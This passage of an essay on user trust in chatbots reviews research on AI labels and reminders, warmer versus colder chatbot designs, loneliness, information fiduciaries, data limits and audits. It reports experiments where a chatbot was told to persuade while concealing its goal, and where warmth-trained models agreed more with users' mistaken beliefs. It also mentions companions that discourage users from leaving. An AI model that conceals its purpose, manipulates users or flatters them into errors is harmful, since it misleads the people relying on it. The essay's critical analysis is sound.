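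The companion laws also leave out many of the services where a conflict of interest is most likely. California's law doesn't apply to a bot used only for customer service. New York's doesn't either, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. China excludes customer service and work assistants that offer no continuing emotional interaction. These exclusions make sense if the danger is emotional dependence, but a bank's assistant can steer a customer towards an expensive loan without acting as a companion.

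### What a label changes

Kleinert and colleagues tested whether an AI label stops people from feeling close to their conversation partner. Students at German universities spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to questions designed to bring strangers together quickly. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, using some written by real students and others written by a language model playing invented students. Some participants believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a human, regardless of who had written the answers.

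People felt less close to a partner labeled as an AI, but they still felt some closeness. They also wrote shorter answers when they believed their partner was an AI. This may mean that they confided less, but the researchers think they were simply less motivated to take part.

Labels can affect judgements of quality too. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research in which people rated the same text much more highly when it was labelled "Human" instead of "AI". It also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people and organisations lost trust by disclosing that they had used AI. In *CompanionSim*, where people judged artificial conversations, a companion's statements about being an AI made people like it less and trust its competence less.

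Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no comparable effect. Everyone in their experiment talked to the same chatbot, which ran on a recent OpenAI model and argued for one of 60 British policies. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One group saw no label, while another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label beforehand and a banner throughout. Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it.

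Nearly 98% of the labelled group remembered the label, so few had overlooked it. An equivalence test, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also used in the trust game, ruled out an effect on persuasion larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

These results are compatible because the studies tested different situations. Kleinert and colleagues compared people who thought their partner was an AI with people who thought it was human, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of revealing a machine that people would otherwise take for a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had already recognized the machine before they read the label. Their comparison is much closer to what happens when a law adds a notice to ChatGPT, and it suggests that the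 notice will change very little.

But the two experiments also measured different things. People might feel less close to a machine and still find its arguments convincing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite other research in which an AI persuaded people about equally well whether they thought it was an AI or a human. Neither experiment followed users who had been talking to the same companion for months.

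### Why knowing isn't enough

People may keep reacting socially to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, as the idea that computers are social actors implies. Similarly, someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer. The Uehiro Oxford Institute doubts that notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" are enough, and warns that even cleverer measures may not override such deep tendencies of the mind. That notice is also about the chatbot's ability, so a user could respond by checking every fact and still believe that the chatbot wants the best for her.

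The comparison with an illusion is limited because some of what users get from a chatbot is real. A man who feels calmer after telling his AI companion about a bad day really does feel calmer. Kleinert and colleagues mention two theories of human relationships that researchers have applied to AI. In social penetration theory, people grow closer by gradually revealing more about themselves. In social exchange theory, they stay in relationships whose benefits outweigh the burdens. Both processes could continue when users know they are talking to a machine. Some researchers doubt that the theories fit, since an AI has no personal history or life of its own.

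Attachment can also develop through conversation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that users expressed dependence on AI companions after sharing their problems and receiving support. They came to trust the companions' judgement and advice. Users could be badly hurt when a companion's behaviour changed, and one woman told hers, "I don't know what changed between us".

A reminder that she was talking to an AI would not have answered her, but if the company had recently updated the model, a notice of the update might have. She would have known that the company had changed its product and that nothing had gone wrong "between us". It isn't clear whether an update was the cause in her case, but companies do make such changes, as users of GPT-4o discovered.

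### Could reminders hurt lonely people?

Supporters of repeated reminders accept that users know they are talking to a machine. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Alex Bores says that people know a companion is an AI but begin to treat it as a person anyway. He believes that a reminder interrupts this process before it leads to attachment. On this view, a reminder works by drawing users' attention to something they already know.

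The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo disagree. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they cite several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots while fully aware that the chatbots weren't human. They see no evidence that reminders would prevent this. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper.

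They also give two reasons why reminders might do harm. First, people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or spread gossip at school. Confiding makes them feel closer to it, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was supposed to weaken. Second, some users take comfort from a companion chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. Telling an isolated user that the only one who seems to support her is a machine may make her feel more alone.

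Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the worst case, reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could contribute to suicidal thoughts. A desperate user might see death as a way to join a companion who can't be reached in this world. They note that one young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join the chatbot. That is a reason for great care, but it doesn't show that a reminder played any part in the death.

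The argument about confiding seems the weaker of the two. Lucas and colleagues found that people were less afraid to open up to a computer than to a human, but companion users already believe they are talking to a machine, so a reminder can't give them that reassurance for the first time. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, the AI label also led people to write less. The argument about loneliness doesn't depend on telling users something new, because a reminder of a fact they already know can still hurt, as it can for someone who has lost a relative.

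Bores's argument is probably the best available answer to the opinion paper, although he made it before the paper appeared. If reminding people of something they already know can distress them, it may also slow a growing attachment. Both sides therefore need evidence on how repeated reminders affect people who use companion chatbots for weeks or months, which the experiments described here don't provide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation without making people feel colder towards the chatbot, which counts slightly against Bores. But their participants were discussing policy with an unfamiliar chatbot and had no attachment that the banner could interrupt.

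The timing of the notices also matters. Few conversations presumably last three hours, so New York's repeated reminder will mostly reach the heaviest users. China's pop-up is for people who already seem dependent. Both groups may have the most to gain from an interruption, but they are also the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. The two researchers think the risk depends on the subject of the conversation. A notice during a chat about recipes, for example, is unlikely to upset anyone. They want to keep reminders but find out when a company should send one.

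Researchers could test whether reminders help by comparing how lonely and attached adult users of the same companion app become in New York and California. Because the state laws differ, these users should see regular reminders in New York but often not in California. The comparison would not work if the company has shown the New York notice to everybody.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

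Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions. These stated the position it would argue for and told it to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others.

People in this group argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They weren't noticeably angrier, and after the two compulsory rounds they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label. They seem to have been warier of the chatbot but still willing to talk to it.

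This is much better than the result in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only about a seventh of the chatbot's persuasive effect, and even that reduction could be due to chance. People may find it easier to argue with a political claim than with a book recommendation, because most of them know some objections to a policy but none to a novel they haven't read.

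The content of the notice may matter even more. Readers in the bookshop learned that the chatbot would promote certain books, while participants in the political experiment learned that someone had ordered the chatbot to hide its purpose from them, which would put most people on their guard. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the goal, the method and the concealment together, so they can't say which of these caused the effect. If it was the concealment, a disclosure of interest from an ordinary company would have a smaller effect, because the company would have nothing so damning to reveal.

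Everyone in the experiment had also heard that the chatbot was working for "a campaign promoting this policy", which is a basic disclosure of interest. People who learned the details were far less persuaded than people who knew only this. So a line such as "provided by OpenAI" may not achieve much. The borrower would probably need to hear that the lender pays more if she chooses five years.

Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing interest disclosure, but it still falls short of one that does. The notice didn't include the provider's name or what would happen to the conversation afterwards. Participants weren't asking for help and had no history with the chatbot. None of the experiments in this section tested a notice that names the company behind a chatbot or explains how it uses the data, which is what someone who confides in a companion most needs to know.

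*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) cites research in which many people believed that laws such as HIPAA, which protects medical records in the United States, covered their conversations with chatbots. Most chatbot services fall outside those laws. A one-sentence notice could correct this mistake and, unlike "You are talking to an AI", would give people information they didn't have. But it might not stop them from confiding in the chatbot. In the experiment on flossing, people whose chatbot quoted their old answers worried more about their privacy but wrote just as much.

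Companies have little reason to volunteer what their chatbots are trying to do. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned the chatbot's aim, they found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no such effect, so a company that discloses nothing more can comply with the law with almost no harm to its reputation.

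People may also get used to interest disclosures and stop reading them, as they have with cookie banners. A company can also lie in a disclosure, and while users can usually tell that they are talking to a machine, they can't see who has paid for the answer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that these disclosures should be binding and that auditors should be able to check them.

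## What changes to products and laws would give users better grounds for trust?

When users expect more loyalty from a chatbot than its provider owes them, the provider can make the chatbot seem less like a friend so that they expect less, or lawmakers can require the provider to meet some of those expectations. The woman choosing a loan would be safer if a plain, impersonal chatbot prompted her to check its advice elsewhere. She would also be safer with a warm one if the law stopped its provider from favouring lenders that pay it. Redesigning the chatbot helps only if users then behave differently, and legal rules must be enforced to work.

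### Making replies less humanlike

Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, collected ways to make a chatbot's replies seem less human. They found nine in earlier research, then asked 350 Americans to rewrite real replies from a pool of 700. The combined list has 28 kinds of edit, including these:

| Kind of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove personal opinions | "My favorite movie is" | "An iconic movie is" |
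| Remove claims to physical experience | "I've never seen a homeless person." | "AI tools do not inhabit the physical world" |
| Stop counting the chatbot among humans | "we can help create" | "People can help create" |
| Sound more like a machine | "Keep up the good work and you'll have plenty of cuttings to share." | "Your efficiency means that you may have a surplus of cuttings." |

Users lose nothing from some of these edits. For example, a chatbot has never walked down a street, so it becomes more accurate when it stops implying that it has. Other edits remove what many people like about talking to a chatbot, and together they can delete an entire reply. Cheng and colleagues suggest that "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" may need three edits, to remove the word "I", the sympathy and the question.

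Edits can also backfire. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it was a teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say that it was "a young AI" in those years, which still implies that it had a childhood. Others removed expressions of doubt because they thought these sounded human. Removing them may make a chatbot seem less like a person, but it may also lead users to trust its answers too much.

If such edits work, users should have fewer reasons to think of the chatbot as a friend, and so fewer misplaced expectations. But there is little evidence that they work. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a chatbot's replies, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human, and Cheng and colleagues did not test how their own list affected trust. Small edits may achieve little, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found almost no difference in trust between their most and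 least humanlike chatbots.

### Keeping the company in view

Making a chatbot less humanlike doesn't necessarily make the company behind it more visible. Cheng and colleagues list an edit that changes "I am Claude" to "This is an AI language model". The new wording sounds less like a person, but it removes the one word that could tell a user whose product she is using.

One edit from earlier research has the chatbot say who created it and for what purpose. A provider could build the same idea into the interface. Suppose a chatbot with a memory brings up a borrower's shaky job. Beside the message, the screen could show that the company saved this fact on 3 March, with a button to delete it. The borrower would still benefit from the memory, but she would also see that it is a record the company keeps.

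This might weaken split trust, because it would remind users of the provider while they talk to the persona. The Dutch study of customer service chatbots suggests that such prompts bring the organisation to mind, but it didn't measure whether people then trusted the chatbot less or told it less.

Making the provider more visible could also increase trust transfer, because someone who sees a company's name beside every helpful answer may come to think better of the company. Businesses display their logos for this reason. A notice about stored data is less likely than a logo to have this effect, because users may dislike what it discloses about the company's conduct.

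### A month with a colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what a less friendly design would change. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers set the chatbot's manner with a *steering vector* rather than written instructions. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the vector is a trained pattern that makes the model seek a relationship with the user when added to those numbers. With the pattern added, the model joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and revealed things about itself. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five strengths, from −1 for the coldest to +1 for the friendliest,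 with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people who used one of the two friendlier versions of the chatbot rated it about 14 points closer to a friend than people who used one of the two colder versions. On average, participants still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. The friendlier versions also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended.

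But people were only 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information with the friendlier versions. Their comfort was high with every version, averaging 68 out of 100. A colder design might therefore reduce misplaced expectations but do little to stop people from confiding. Both conclusions are tentative, because seeing a chatbot as a friend isn't the same as trusting it like one, and people may say they are comfortable sharing things they wouldn't actually share.

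People found the colder versions just as helpful as the friendlier ones. In the first session, they found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points, because the friendlier versions had become less engaging to them and the colder ones more so. A company that surveys users after one conversation will therefore overestimate how much they want a friendly chatbot in the long run. The preference for more humanlike AI that people expressed after a few minutes with GPT-4o might also weaken with longer use.

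A chatbot can also be too cold. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the trial, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version. People liked the friendliest version less than the moderately friendly one and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as a setting of 0.28, while appeal and attachment peaked at around 0.5. On these figures, making such a model somewhat friendlier would have made people more attached to it.

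### Warmth and wrong answers

Training a chatbot to be warm can also make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, and compared each model with its original.

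The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average in its main analysis was 7.4, or about seven extra mistakes per 100 questions. That is still a lot, because some of the original models rarely made mistakes.

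The difference grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London as the capital of France, and to about 12 points when the user said they were sad. People also soften the truth for a friend who is upset, but they can come back to the subject a week later, while a chatbot may never correct its mistake.

Suppose the borrower writes that she is frightened of losing her job and thinks the five-year loan will cost her less overall, when it would cost about $1,390 more in interest. If the results of Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher apply to her chatbot, a warm version would be more likely to agree with her when she most needed correcting.

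The researchers ruled out other explanations. When they trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop by the smallest model, so the training had not simply damaged them. Using the system prompt to tell a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

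All five models date from 2024, and the researchers trained them only for warmth. A company can train for warmth and accuracy together, so the two need not conflict. The experiment is still a good reason for companies to recheck a chatbot's accuracy whenever they change its personality, particularly with users who are upset or mistaken. It also strengthens the case for reducing warmth in chatbots that give medical or financial advice, since users may take a warm manner as a sign that the chatbot is looking after them, and in these models warmth came with worse answers.

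### What lonely users could lose

Some people use a chatbot for company, and a colder one could be a loss for them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and three colleagues, reports that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. De Freitas has also looked at these apps critically, as he led the study of companions that try to stop users from saying goodbye. Another marketing scholar, quoted in Schoenberger's article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, calls the paper the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

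Studies lasting several weeks have not found a lasting benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the health of their social lives. Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month, and people's emotional and social health did not improve.

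These findings are compatible, since a chat can cheer someone up for an evening without having a lasting effect. However, neither of the longer studies specifically recruited lonely people, so averaging the results could have hidden a benefit for the loneliest users. The humanlike manner may be part of what helps them. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a review of research on older people, describes a study of a voice assistant in which lonelier participants were more likely to greet the device as they would a person. Those who did so tended to become less lonely afterwards. That is a correlation, but it is a reason to be cautious about making every chatbot talk like a machine.

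Some people would accept this loss because they think companion chatbots are addictive. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence on a questionnaire. Such figures are hard to interpret. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers often use "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, and that some never define their terms. Most of the studies also surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it.

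Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reached a similar conclusion from 51 publications. Only 22 provided direct evidence on how using conversational AI relates to people's psychology, and none of those supported a firm causal account. Yan reserves the word "dependence" for cases where people lose control over their use or it harms their lives. By that standard, being fond of a chatbot or using it every day isn't an addiction. Yan worked alone and didn't keep full records of the searches, but Dagnino and colleagues searched more systematically and found much the same weaknesses in the research.

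The trial by Kirk and colleagues is stronger evidence of a risk because the researchers randomly assigned people to friendlier or colder versions of the chatbot. About 23% of participants grew sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less. Roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one. The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency forming, but it is not a diagnosis of addiction.

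A reasonable compromise would be to stop chatbots from claiming a body or a childhood, give those that advise on money or health a fairly plain manner, and let adults choose a warm companion. People who choose a companion would depend on how the company behind the persona acts.

### A duty of loyalty

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act loyally in another's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed that digital companies should be "information fiduciaries" who owe care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people whose data they hold. In a summary reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020), he argues for this because people depend on these companies and are vulnerable to them, while the companies use people's data to predict and control their behavior.

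In his 2023 essay, Schneier calls for the law to hold the people who control AI assistants to a higher standard, as it does doctors, lawyers and accountants. Those professionals are held to that standard because their work requires unusual access to people's affairs, and he thinks AI assistants will need at least as much access. He also criticises lawmakers for regulating AI systems instead of the people who control them, which in his view repeats the mistake of treating the chatbot as the one who can be trustworthy.

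In the 2025 version of the essay, Schneier leaves out the passage on fiduciaries and asks for laws on how much AI services can spy on their users and when they can manipulate them. Such laws might be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, because a company can tell in advance what the rules forbid. But they cover only the kinds of disloyalty lawmakers have thought of.

A duty of loyalty would bring companies' conduct closer to what users already expect. The borrower assumes that the chatbot would have mentioned any payment from a lender. Under a strict duty, the provider would have to tell her about the payment or refuse it, and could not let it influence the advice. This would protect her even if she read no notices and still liked the chatbot. The duty would also make split trust less dangerous, because the company would have to behave more like the persona she trusts.

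The benefit of a fiduciary duty would depend on what it covered. A duty that applied only to data might forbid a chatbot's provider to sell a list of worried borrowers, yet allow it to recommend the lender that paid it most. Balkin developed his idea of a fiduciary duty for companies that collect data, and Schneier also writes of a "data fiduciary". Chatbots also give advice, so their providers' duty should cover that too.

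*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) makes the best-known objection to the proposal. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If a company makes its money by using people's data against their interests, its directors can't be fully loyal to both shareholders and users. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes Khan and Pozen as arguing that the proposal would solve only a small part of the problem, and that even this would mean "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", weakening the basic principles of fiduciary law, or both.

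Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), where he repeated his argument from users' dependence and placed it within a wider trend of treating privacy as a matter of loyalty and trust. The natural answer on shareholders is that they are entitled only to profits the company can make lawfully. A factory's directors can't break safety law just because doing so would be profitable. Investment advisers in the United States owe a fiduciary duty to their clients, even when they work for a company with shareholders. If a legislature imposed a duty of loyalty on chatbot providers, their directors would have to comply with it too.

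That seems to answer the legal objection, but not the practical one. A company that depends on advertising would have an incentive to interpret loyalty as narrowly as the courts allowed. Khan and Pozen also fear that the idea encourages complacency about these companies' power and leads people to give up on stronger regulation too early. A user who hears that her chatbot's provider owes her a lawyer's loyalty might become less cautious, even if the duty requires very little of the company.

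By 2020, American lawmakers were considering the information fiduciary model in proposed privacy laws, according to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). The case for applying the model to chatbots rests on an analogy with the professions, not on evidence of how chatbot companies behave under such a duty.

### Limits on keeping and selling conversations

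A narrower law could restrict what a provider may do with conversations. It could require the provider to delete them after a set time unless the user asks to keep them, ban their sale, and bind any later owner of the service to the same rules.

Limits on keeping conversations would protect people who trust a chatbot but not the company behind it, because the limits apply however much a user confides and whatever she thinks of the company. This is a considerable advantage if people are comfortable confiding even in a cold chatbot, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests. But the limits would not prevent biased advice, since a provider can recommend a sponsor's loan without keeping the conversation.

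The obvious drawback is that a chatbot would remember less. In the trial, participants whose chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations clearly noticed, but they found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful than other participants found theirs. People who use a chatbot for a long project at work would probably miss its memory more, so they should be able to switch it on. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, recommends "privacy-respecting defaults" along with options for users who prefer something else.

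Users could also hold the record themselves. Schneier is working on a digital wallet that uses Solid, a technical standard for personal data stores. The user keeps her information in the wallet instead of leaving it with many companies, and lets each app read or change particular parts. If she switched chatbots, she could take her history with her and withdraw the first company's permission. Schneier says early demonstrations already work, but he has an interest in the wallet's success. The wallet can't make a company delete what it has already copied, so users would still need a law requiring deletion.

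### Chatbots that belong to the public

Schneier's other proposal is *public AI models*, which universities, non-profit groups or governments would build and individuals could run themselves. These models would be politically accountable, and anyone could build on them. He distinguishes them from company models that the public can use for free and from open-source models. They could be trained on private data, such as medical records, if their makers protected it. He wants public models to compete with commercial ones, not replace them.

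A public provider would have no shareholders to please and no need to take money from lenders, which would remove one reason for biased advice. If the borrower ran the model on her own computer, no provider would need to hold her conversations, which would protect her secrets better than any promise about storing them.

However, the same model on a government's servers could give officials a record of what citizens say in private, and many people would rather confide in a company. A public model could also be as humanlike as a commercial one, so its users might still mistake it for a friend, and it would still make errors. Users would be better protected from commercial conflicts of interest but would need some assurance against political ones. A business could also build a sales assistant on a public model and instruct it to favour sponsors, so public ownership of the model would not protect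 everyone who used it.

### Who would check?

A duty, a ban on sales and a promise not to accept money for answers work only if someone can detect a breach. An independent audit could give chatbot users grounds for institutional trust, as safety inspections give them to airline passengers. JCOTS also recommends transparency rules that would make independent public oversight easier.

The audits that governments are introducing for large AI developers mainly concern severe safety risks, not loyalty to users. A company could pass such an audit even if its chatbot steered worried borrowers towards expensive loans.

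A loyalty audit could repeat Wu and colleagues' flight test on a company's actual chatbot, compare the chatbot's recommendations with and without payment from a sponsor, and inspect its system prompt and advertising contracts. The language models that Maier and colleagues used as judges disagreed widely about how many replies concealed a sponsorship. Auditors would do better to count how often the chatbot recommends the more expensive product, because that count is less open to dispute.

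To check how a company handles users' secrets, an auditor could open test accounts, confide something distinctive, delete it and then search the company's systems for it. Outside researchers don't have the access this would require. The auditor would also have to repeat the test regularly, because a provider can change its chatbot's instructions in an afternoon.

An audit can't correct what users believe about a chatbot, because most would never read the report, and those who judge a chatbot by its manner would still trust one that had failed. Schneier therefore wants penalties large enough to change how companies behave. If the penalty for a failed audit exceeded the referral fees the provider had earned from the lender, the borrower would have some protection even if she had never heard of the audit.
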